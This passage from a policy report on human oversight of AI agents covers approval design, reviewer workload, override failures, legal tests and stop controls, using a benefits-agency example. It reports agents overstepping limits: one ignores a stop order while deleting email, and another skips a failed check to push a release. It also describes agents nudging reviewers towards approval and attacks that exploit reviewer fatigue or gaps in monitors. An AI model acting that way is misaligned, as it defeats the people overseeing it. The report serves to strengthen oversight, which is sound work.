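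Approval just before the last step may come too late to be much use. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically entered 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. A language model did the tracing, so the figures are approximate, but they support checking early as well as late. The Singapore bank OCBC does this with agents that draft memos on the source of a client's wealth. According to IMDA's case study, staff review the work after the agents assess the income documents, and they also approve the final memo.

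### Why software limits are firmer than instructions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. A language model treats an instruction as one more piece of text to take into account. It may misread the instruction, lose track of it during a long task, or follow a contrary instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document. A software limit works regardless of how the model reads its instructions, because the payment system can reject any suspension that lacks the official's approval. IMDA therefore prefers fixed limits in software, especially for riskier actions, but accepts that some risks, often including "unusual behaviour", are too hard to define by fixed rules.

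The limit has to cover every route to the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent whose command to release software failed a preliminary check, so it tried again with a setting that skipped the check. Suppose the benefits agent needs an official's signature to suspend a payment, but can record without one that a claimant has moved abroad, which stops the payment automatically. The signature requirement would not protect claimants, because the agent could stop their payments without it.

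Each approval should apply only to the claimant, amount and date that the official saw, and the software should require a new approval if any of them changes. IMDA recommends refusing an action by default if nobody is available to approve it. That default suits suspensions, but a claimant waiting for a restored payment has no money, so the agency needs a deputy who can approve restorations when the usual caseworker is away.

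### What a request must show

Suppose the agent finds an old address in the employment register, writes to the claimant there, and proposes a suspension because she does not reply. Every step is within its permissions, and it is true that the claimant did not reply. But an official who sees only the final request cannot know that the letter went to the wrong address.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested what reviewers need to see to catch problems like this. Eighty volunteers each used one of four displays to judge 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's original instructions.

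| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

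Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which also took them longer to read. The benefit of organising the same facts better is less certain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with better organisation than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

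A clearer display can also make people overconfident. In a 12-person study (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026), a redesigned summary helped participants find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

A request to suspend a benefit should show:

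- the legal ground for suspension and any rule that protects the claimant;
- the exact payment and the date it would stop;
- the conflicting records, with dates of birth, and any evidence the agent looked for but could not find;
- the earlier steps that the proposal relies on, including where the agent sent its letters;
- whether the agency can undo the suspension, and how quickly.

*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether an action can be undone. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents might subtly nudge people towards approval, so the software should build the approval request from its own logs and not let the agent write it.

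### How many reviewers it takes

The number of reviewers an institution needs is

*reviewers* = *cases* × *minutes per case* ÷ *productive minutes per reviewer*

Suppose a caseworker needs 8 minutes to check the agent's result on an ordinary claim, and has 6 hours a day for checking after breaks, meetings and other work. Checking all 2,000 claims takes 16,000 minutes. Each caseworker has 360 minutes a day, so the agency needs about 44 caseworkers.

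| Arrangement | Claims a day | Time per claim | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every claim | 2,000 | 8 minutes | About 44 |
| Review one claim in ten | 200 | 8 minutes | Between 4 and 5 |
| Three reviewers cover every claim | 2,000 | About half a minute | 3 |
| Three reviewers work carefully | 135 | 8 minutes | 3 |

An auditor can use the same calculation to detect nominal review. She needs the number of decisions the institution says people reviewed, the reviewers' working hours, and the time a careful review takes, which she can measure by timing a few reviewers on a dozen files. If the agency says three caseworkers review all 2,000 claims, they have 32 seconds for each. They have time to review only 135 claims carefully, so at most about 7% can have had the review the agency describes.

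If the agency replies that most claims are simple, the auditor should ask how long each file was open. A mixture of very short and very long reviews might support the agency, but 2,000 reviews of about 30 seconds each would not. IMDA also suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change the agent's actions, because a low rate may mean they are rubber-stamping. But a very accurate agent also produces a low rate, so the timing is stronger evidence. Even so, having enough time doesn't prove that reviewers used it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many reviewers catch.

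By the same calculation, the benefits agency that passed all seven tests of control gives its official too many cases. She needs 400 minutes to review 100 cases, which fits into an eight-hour day only if she does nothing else. In six productive hours, she can review 90. The cap of 120 proposals a day is therefore too high, because it assumes she spends all eight hours reviewing.

### What happens as requests accumulate

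*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who gets tired. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of requests exceeds a set capacity. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20%. Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately difficult. With a capacity of 25 requests, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 42% when 64% of the actions were sent. Across the three capacities Turan tried, the safest share to send was between 64% and 72%.

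In the model, an attacker could also exploit fatigue by burying one malicious request among harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for approval, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success.

Turan's study is a simulation, and its result follows from its assumption about how reviewers tire. It shows that extra requests can make a system less safe, but not at what point this happens with real reviewers. Agencies should not use its percentages to set their approval rates.

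Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company paid 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own code, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been approving prompts fastest from the start. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated alternative. Even so, the early rate is far below what Turan's model assumes, which is that a fresh reviewer catches everything.

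Testers did much better in Hossain and colleagues' study, refusing 45% of unsafe requests even with the barest prompt. One likely reason is that half of the requests were unsafe, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The benefits official's situation is somewhere in between, with about one wrongful suspension in every ten proposals.

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and many stop answering them. Anthropic's earlier field study found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among people with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they were actively monitoring it. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't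 show how many problems users missed.

*Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or deadlines more than trust. An agency therefore shouldn't automate an action just because staff have approved it for months. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files, and in 80 of them the user had turned approvals off. In 31 of the reports, the prompts were uninformative because they showed a command but not its effect on the files.

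People also take shortcuts when the work is hard to check. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' company, Microsoft. The developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. But some found the agent's code so hard to review that they treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. An official could make a similar mistake by treating the agent's "records conflict" label as proof that the records conflict.

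### Alternatives to approving everything

Sampling is the simplest alternative. Checking one claim in ten at random gives a good estimate of the overall error rate, but it leaves about nine in ten errors uncorrected and can miss rare faults. If a fault affects five claims a day, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is only 41% on any given day. Over five days the chance rises to 93%, but by then the fault has affected 25 claims. Even when an affected claim is sampled, the caseworker still has to recognise the fault. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, so the sampled file should include the original records and the steps the agent took.

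Risk-based routing sends people the cases most likely to be wrong or harmful. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about medical records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system gave its confidence in its answers, and those below a threshold went to a clinician. Without review, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. But to meet the same 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. With 2,000 claims at 8 minutes each, that difference would be about four full-time reviewers.

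These figures depend on the untested assumption that clinicians would be right in 90% of the cases they reviewed. A benefits agency would also want far more than 76% reliability. The main weakness of this kind of routing is that it misses mistakes the model makes with high confidence, and Google's Gemini models reported 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases. Before relying on confidence scores, an agency should test them on its own claims. It should also keep reviewing a sample of the claims that the system does not send to people.

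Whoever sets the routing rules also needs to decide cases in advance rather than defer them. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group set standing rules for types of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". The share of overreaching actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who reviewed each action separately. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved many actions they should have stopped. Reviewing every action worked best here, but 18 requests is a light load. The agency should set as many rules as it can to "allow" or "never" and save "ask" for cases that need judgement.

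People seem to pay more attention when they approve a plan than when they approve each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, though some of those rejections probably reflect a user's preference for a different approach rather than a danger. Plan approval can't catch problems that arise later. Of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues traced, 37 began while agents were setting up or planning the work, and 34 began while they were carrying it out. A sensible plan can also mislead people. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people often justified accepting a wrong answer by pointing to the agent's reasonable process. If the lead operator approves a plan to write to 300 claimants, software should restrict the agent to the approved list, letter and number of recipients.

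Delaying an action and letting people cancel it gives them time to intervene without requiring them to answer every request. In the earlier example of the failed employment register, the operator noticed the failure within ten minutes, so she could have cancelled every unnecessary letter if the software had held each one for an hour. But the delay only helps if somebody notices the problem before the action takes effect. It also puts the person on the loop, because the action goes ahead unless someone cancels it, so the agency cannot use it for suspensions, which legally require the official's decision.

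Automated monitors can check every action without fatigue. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code allows harmless actions, such as reading files, and uses a second model to check riskier ones against the user's requests. That model does not receive the agent's explanations, so they cannot influence its decisions. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system refers the decision to a person. In Anthropic's experiment, the monitor stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers stopped 13.6%.

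Real overreach was harder to detect. In an earlier test, the monitor blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a similar monitor for the coding tool Cursor, which blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. Users are interrupted in only about 7% of conversations. This saves them a lot of attention, but these figures do not measure how many harmful actions got through. At the benefits agency, a monitor that relied on the same late hospital records as the agent would probably repeat the agent's mistake.

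### Approval points for the benefits agent

The benefits agency can combine these methods. The numbers below are illustrative and based on an assumed three minutes to check a letter or a restored payment.

| Action | Software limit | Human review | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare records | Read-only access to listed databases | A caseworker checks 50 random results | 400 |
| Report an unusual result, such as one that changes when the agent repeats the check | Holds the result | A caseworker decides about 50 | 400 |
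| Ask a claimant for documents | One-hour delay and a daily maximum | A caseworker approves about 20 letters to claimants marked as vulnerable | 60 |
| Restore a payment | Requires a corrected employer record | A caseworker approves about 40; after a successful audit, only those that take a claimant's total arrears above €2,000 | 120 |
| Suspend a payment | Requires approval of that exact suspension; no more than 90 proposals a day | The official decides each one | 360 |
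| Change bank details | No access | None, because the agent cannot do it | 0 |

The first four rows take 980 minutes, which three caseworkers can manage in their 1,080 productive minutes.

The official has no time to spare. The agent currently finds grounds for about 100 suspensions a day, so a cap of 90 would leave ten more waiting each day, and the backlog would reach 200 in 20 working days. The agent could first ask claimants for documents in the ten cases with the weakest evidence, though some of those cases will still come back as proposals. If the backlog keeps growing, the agency needs to appoint a deputy with the same legal power or require stronger evidence before the agent proposes a suspension.

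The caseworkers' 100 spare minutes are enough for 12 more unusual results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity does not grow just because agents produce more work. So if more than 62 unusual results arrive in a day, the software should hold the excess and slow the agent's intake of new claims, while existing payments continue. Otherwise the caseworkers will have to work faster, and their review will gradually become nominal again.

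## Making sure a person can and will override

Reviewers who have enough time may still fail to overturn a bad decision. An override, in which a person replaces or reverses one output or action, takes five steps. The benefits agent's mistake shows what each step requires of the official. The agent wrote to a claimant at an old address, received no reply and proposed to suspend her payment.

| Step | What the official has to do | What commonly prevents it |
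|---|---|---|
| Notice | See that the letter went to an address the claimant had left | The screen omits the address, or a long run of correct proposals has dulled her attention |
| Understand | Realise that the claimant probably never received the letter | She doesn't know where the agent gets its addresses |
| Judge | Conclude that the agent is wrong to propose a suspension | Automation bias, or too little recent practice in deciding claims herself |
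| Dare | Refuse, knowing that her manager will see the refusal | Targets, blame or extra paperwork |
| Act | Record the refusal and get the address corrected, so that the agent doesn't propose the same suspension tomorrow | No authority over the record, or a slow process for changing it |

A failure at any step prevents the override. If the official succeeds nine times in ten at each step she reaches, she completes 59% of the overrides she should (0.9⁵ for five steps). Training her to notice more errors will achieve little if her manager punishes refusals.

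### Noticing and understanding

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied where people's checks fail. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks, and in two others it failed an automatic check and a comment pointed out the fault. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, meaning one that passed the check. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results.

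One of these defects made a billing program ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not expose it. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should then be zero. Most participants checked something, but often not in a way that would expose the defect.

| Where the attempt ended | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the required one | 6 |
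| Only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| A check for a plausible but unrelated fault | 5 |
| Evidence of the defect, which the participant misread | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, then, the participant never had evidence of the defect to interpret. Participants still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the failures. Asking an official whether she is sure is therefore a poor test of her review.

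Counting an overseer's clicks is no better a measure of her oversight. Participants who fixed a defect spent 62% of the task not typing, against 43% for those who didn't, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took longer (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though some of the extra time went into the repair itself. Gaze and heart-rate measurements did not reliably distinguish good oversight from bad. Python skill was more informative: beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The beginner group had only six people and the advanced group seven, but the result suggests that an agency should choose overseers for their knowledge of benefits law rather than their familiarity with the software.

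A visible failure seemed to sharpen people's attention only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between them. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the finding as suggestive. If it holds, it would be a problem for benefits officials, who typically see several correct proposals between wrong ones.

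People who failed tended to run checks that could not have revealed the problem. This finding is more useful than the overall success rate of 39%, which should not be applied to an office because the researchers planted the faults, one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes, and success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

### Judging, daring and acting

An official who has the right facts may still defer to the software. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the research on this tendency, called automation bias, which leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a caseworker approves a wrongful suspension. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the system did not flag, as when a caseworker overlooks an underpayment because the agent reported nothing unusual.

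Researchers can measure errors of commission by having people decide first and then showing them the AI's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes counting how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar design to compare members of the US public with US Army officer cadets at West Point. Participants identified something, saw advice that contradicted them and could change their answer. The rate of switching to a wrong answer was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among the cadets. Cadets differ from the public in many ways, so the gap does not show that training caused the lower rate. The design also does not measure errors of omission.

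Failure to override can be much more common when the machine is already acting. A Financial Times column in The Straits Times describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object.

A little extra effort also discourages people from correcting a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they already had a favourable view of AI. Many approval screens make refusing harder than approving, because a reviewer can approve with one click but must write a justification to refuse. An agency that wants reasons should ask for them for both approvals and refusals, or let reviewers choose them from a short list.

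Fear of consequences is a bigger deterrent. An official who refuses a correct proposal can be visibly blamed for the mistake, but if she approves a wrong one she can say she followed the system. In 2019 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, advised that reviewers need both the authority to override an AI system and confidence that nobody will penalise them for it, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). A written assurance is weak evidence of that confidence if the official's appraisal still includes her refusal rate.

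Recognising an error also achieves nothing unless the response corrects it. Wang and colleagues traced failed agent runs and found that something flagged a problem in 31% of them, but no response corrected the underlying mistake. These were mostly cases of software agents checking one another, but an office can fail in the same way if the official refuses a suspension and nobody corrects the address.

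### Loss of skill

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. Automation takes over the routine work that keeps people skilled and leaves them the rare, difficult cases that most require those skills. A person who mainly watches also knows less about the current state of the process when she suddenly has to intervene. Better automation may therefore leave its supervisor less prepared to step in when it fails.

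Colonoscopy provides a direct test, because AI that highlights possible growths on the screen can be switched off. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that across 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors, the share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

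A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
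| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the software than before getting it. But the trial can't rule out a meaningful loss. For the experienced doctors, the interval around the odds ratio (0.76 to 1.12) is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. Data on the inexperienced doctors were also limited, since three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The settings differed too. The Norwegian doctors stopped using AI altogether in the last phase, whereas in Poland it had become part of routine practice, which might have encouraged doctors to rely on it.

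The two studies suggest that skill loss is a real risk but not inevitable. The doctors in both studies still performed every procedure themselves. An official who only signs an agent's proposals gets much less practice, so her skill could fade faster. The agency could have her decide some claims each month from the original records before she sees the agent's proposals.

### Whether oversight rules give cover to bad systems

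Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveys 41 such policies and argues that they can make matters worse. Green argues that people generally cannot do what the policies ask of them, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of a bad algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and both the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves it.

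Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Reviewers of a usually reliable agent stop looking for evidence, lose practice and tire of approving things. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, the agent may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve. It may even learn which failures people tend to miss. Much of their evidence comes from self-reports and from studies of other kinds of AI use, including one of brain activity during essay writing. The feedback loop is their hypothesis, and they do not measure it in a deployed system.

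An obvious reply is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts and expects authorisation. They do think that better design can help, and propose training, breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and a separation between overseers and anyone who benefits from approval. These are sensible proposals, but the authors do not test them as a package. The evidence for individual remedies varies:

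- **Deciding before seeing the AI's answer** reduces over-reliance, according to the research that *Trusting the Tool* summarises. It takes longer, and people may dislike it.
- **Explanations** have had mixed results. They can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it where checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A request that shows both dates of birth is therefore safer than one with a persuasive paragraph.
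- **Feedback** may help. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could also account for some of this, and participants' confidence barely changed.
- **Rotation** still needs a test of whether it improves the oversight of AI agents. It would relieve boredom, but it could also move an experienced official away from the cases she knows best.

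Green's objection is strongest against an agency that has appointed an overseer but never measured how many errors she catches. It is much weaker if the agency can show that she catches most of them, and Green's own proposal includes asking agencies for such evidence. Even a very good overseer would not answer the objection completely, though, because applying an unjust benefits rule accurately does not make it fair.

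### When a sign-off counts in law

Careless review can also change the legal status of a decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It prohibits them unless they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows them (TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*). Suspending a benefit clearly has a legal effect, so the agency's legal position depends on whether the official's signature is enough to keep the decision from being solely automated.

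The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the CJEU, the EU's highest court, which concerned credit scores from the German company SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it made no decision about the applicant because the bank accepted or refused her loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could have avoided the duty to explain its score because another company made the final decision.

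The scope of the ruling is disputed. Bird & Bird's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* questions the court's premise about how lenders use scores, because credit agencies' contracts typically tell lenders to consider other factors too. It also reports the Hamburg data protection authority's view that the ruling extends to AI decision systems more generally. The case involved two companies, so it does not directly settle how carefully an official must review her own agency's software. But if the benefits official signs whatever the agent proposes, a claimant could reasonably argue that the agent's proposal is the decision. The agency could hardly reply that national law allows automation here, because its statute reserves suspensions for the official.

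The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026, and the change does not apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). A decision now counts as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement". UK law generally permits such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, including ways for people to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The law is stricter where a decision relies even partly on sensitive data such as health records. A UK version of the benefits agent that considered hospital stays would probably fall under the stricter rules.

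The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft guide to automated decision-making, says that for human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should be able to change the outcome, understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the data and factors behind the decision. The review must take place before the decision takes effect, and for every person affected. Spot checks are not enough because they leave other cases unreviewed, and designing the system does not count as meaningful involvement either. An audit of 400 restored payments can show that the agent is accurate, but by this standard the other restorations are still solely automated.

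The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers the regulator engaged with believed their recruitment software only supported human decisions, but the evidence indicated that the software was making them. In one case study, a manager reads the applications that the software rates green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Those rejections are solely automated, even though a person clicks the button. The same manager may therefore make a human decision about one applicant and not about another.

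Agents complicate the test because their earlier steps can settle the result. In October 2026 the ICO said that organisations must assess the whole workflow, and that a person's involvement in a single step may not count as meaningful if machines decide the other steps (Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026)). In the old-address case, for example, the agent has already chosen the address and treated silence as evidence by the time the official sees the proposal.

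None of this guidance is final. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, and a statutory code is not expected to take effect until 2027 (Mondaq, *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*). In November the ICO still called its guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming" (*AdTech 3.0*, 2026). Separate guidance on agents is due in spring 2027 (Malcolm, *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, 2026).

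### Testing whether overrides work

Managers and auditors often look first at how many proposals the official refuses. Using the earlier symbols, where *e* is the agent's error rate, *d* the share of errors she catches and *f* the share of correct proposals she wrongly refuses, her override rate is

*override rate* = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Very different situations can therefore produce the same rate. In each row below, the official refuses 35 of 1,740 proposals, or 2%.

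| Situation | Wrong proposals | Caught | Correct proposals refused | Wrongful suspensions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate agent, careful official | 35 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Inaccurate agent, inattentive official | 174 | 30 | 5 | 144 |
| Inaccurate agent, official refuses at random to look independent | 174 | 4 | 31 | 170 |

A low override rate is a reason to investigate, but it isn't proof of a problem, and a target for overrides would only encourage reviewers to reject outputs at random. In 2019 the ICO similarly warned that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output.

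The agency needs to know *d* and *f*, which it can estimate as follows:

1. Take closed claims with known answers, disguise them, and put wrong proposals of realistic kinds into the official's queue. The software must discard these cases after she decides, so that no real payment stops.
2. Count how many she catches, separately for each kind of error.
3. Have an independent colleague recheck every real refusal, to find the correct proposals she overturned, and a random sample of approvals, to find errors that nobody thought to plant.
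4. Record how long she has each file open, and how long the agency takes to correct the underlying record after a refusal. For actions that go ahead unless someone cancels them, measure whether the cancellation arrives in time.
5. Compare the work involved in approving and refusing, read the official's appraisals, and ask her and former reviewers in confidence what happened when they disagreed with the system.

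The official should know that the agency plants errors, but not in which cases. The agency should use the results to improve the arrangement, not to discipline her. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers may reuse the data to judge performance. That would give her another fear besides the one the test is meant to detect. Planted errors can also make oversight look more effective than it is, because people find more errors when errors are common. This matters little if one proposal in ten is already wrong, but a lot if the agent is wrong once in 200 cases.

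Suppose the official reviews 90 cases a day for 20 days, including three planted errors each day. Over the month, she sees 60 planted cases and 1,740 real proposals. The agency has decided beforehand that she should catch at least 80% of each kind of error. She refuses 117 real proposals, and a colleague finds that 109 of the refusals were right. The agency can estimate the total number of real errors by dividing the 109 she caught by her catch rate on planted ones.

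| Kind of error | Planted errors caught | Real errors caught | Estimated real errors | Estimated real errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant shares a name with someone else | 19 of 20 (95%) | 66 | 69 | 3 |
| Claimant was in hospital | 14 of 20 (70%) | 35 | 50 | 15 |
| Letter went to an old address | 3 of 20 (15%) | 8 | 53 | 45 |
| Total | 36 of 60 (60%) | 109 | 172 | 63 |

She refused eight correct proposals, so *f* is about 0.5%, which is good. About 63 people wrongly lost their payments, even though her override rate of 6.7% looks healthy. That estimate is rough because there were only 20 planted cases of each kind. Her true catch rate for old addresses could plausibly be from about 5% to 36%, which would put the number missed between about 14 and 150. Rechecking 200 random approvals would help narrow this range. If the estimate of 63 is right, about eight of the 200 should be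 wrong.

The pattern suggests that she misses errors mostly because of her screen. It shows both dates of birth, so she catches almost every shared name, but it doesn't show where the agent sent its letters. Comparing two addresses requires no judgement, so the software should do it and block the proposal if the addresses differ. Hospital stays are harder to check because the records arrive late, and the agency may need to ask the hospital before suspending anyone who has recently been a patient.

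The other checks turned up problems that don't show in the catch rates. After ten of the 109 correct refusals, the agency took more than two weeks to correct the record, and the agent proposed the same suspension again, giving the official another chance to miss the error. She can approve a case with one click, but to refuse one she must fill out a ten-minute form. Including the planted cases, she refused 153 proposals and spent 1,530 minutes on forms, more than an hour a day that she would have saved by approving everything. The agency should shorten the form before the next test. Until she passes that test, it should also stop the agent from proposing suspensions for failure to reply.

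## Building pause and shutdown controls that work

The agency should bar the agent from one kind of proposal until the official catches more old-address errors, and that is already a mild stop. An override corrects only one decision, so when a fault keeps producing bad decisions, staff need a stop that works before the fault affects many more people. An institution needs several kinds of stop, rather than the single button that the term "kill switch" suggests, because staff can use a mild one on a mere suspicion, whereas a severe one may do harm of its own.

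### From slowing down to shutting down

| Stop | What it halts | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Nothing, but it gives staff longer to react | Every action, including the faulty ones, at a lower rate |
| Block one action type | That action, such as sending letters | All other actions, including other routes to the same result |
| Pause | New steps, while keeping the agent's state so that it can resume | Jobs that other systems have already accepted, and agents that the first one started |
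| Withdraw credentials | New requests that need a login | Sessions that are already open, and other agents with their own credentials |
| Cut network access | The agent's contact with other systems, including the model if it runs elsewhere | Programs on the agent's own machine, and jobs already sent |
| Return to an earlier version | The faulty release | Wrong records that the faulty release created, and any faults in the old version |
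| Return to manual work | The agent's part in the process | The agent itself, unless someone also stops it |
| Shut down | The agent's operation and its access to other systems | Payments already sent, letters already posted, and any agent that nobody knew about |

Suppose the agency sends its bank the day's payment file at 4 p.m. and the lead operator shuts down the agent five minutes later. The bank will still pay according to the file. Anyone the agent wrongly removed will go unpaid until the agency sends a correction, so someone has to list what the agent did before the shutdown and correct any mistakes.

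Agents that the first agent started are harder to stop, because operators may not know they exist. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents can create sub-agents and pass tasks along in ways that operators can't always see. They recommend keeping a register of approved agents, each with its own identity, blocking any agent that is not on it, and setting an expiry time on any authority that one agent passes to another. If the benefits agent starts a helper to search address records, the helper's access might expire after 15 minutes. Even if an operator overlooked the helper, it would keep its access for at most 15 minutes, provided that it couldn't renew that access itself.

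The same guidance recommends that a system keep some of its functions when others fail, and that software automatically restrict an agent's permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly. The benefits agent could lose its permission to write to claimants but continue to compare records. A partial stop is safe only if staff know which part has failed. If they don't, they should block all the agent's actions at the point where they reach the payment and letter systems, then look for the cause.

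### Safe states where stopping also harms

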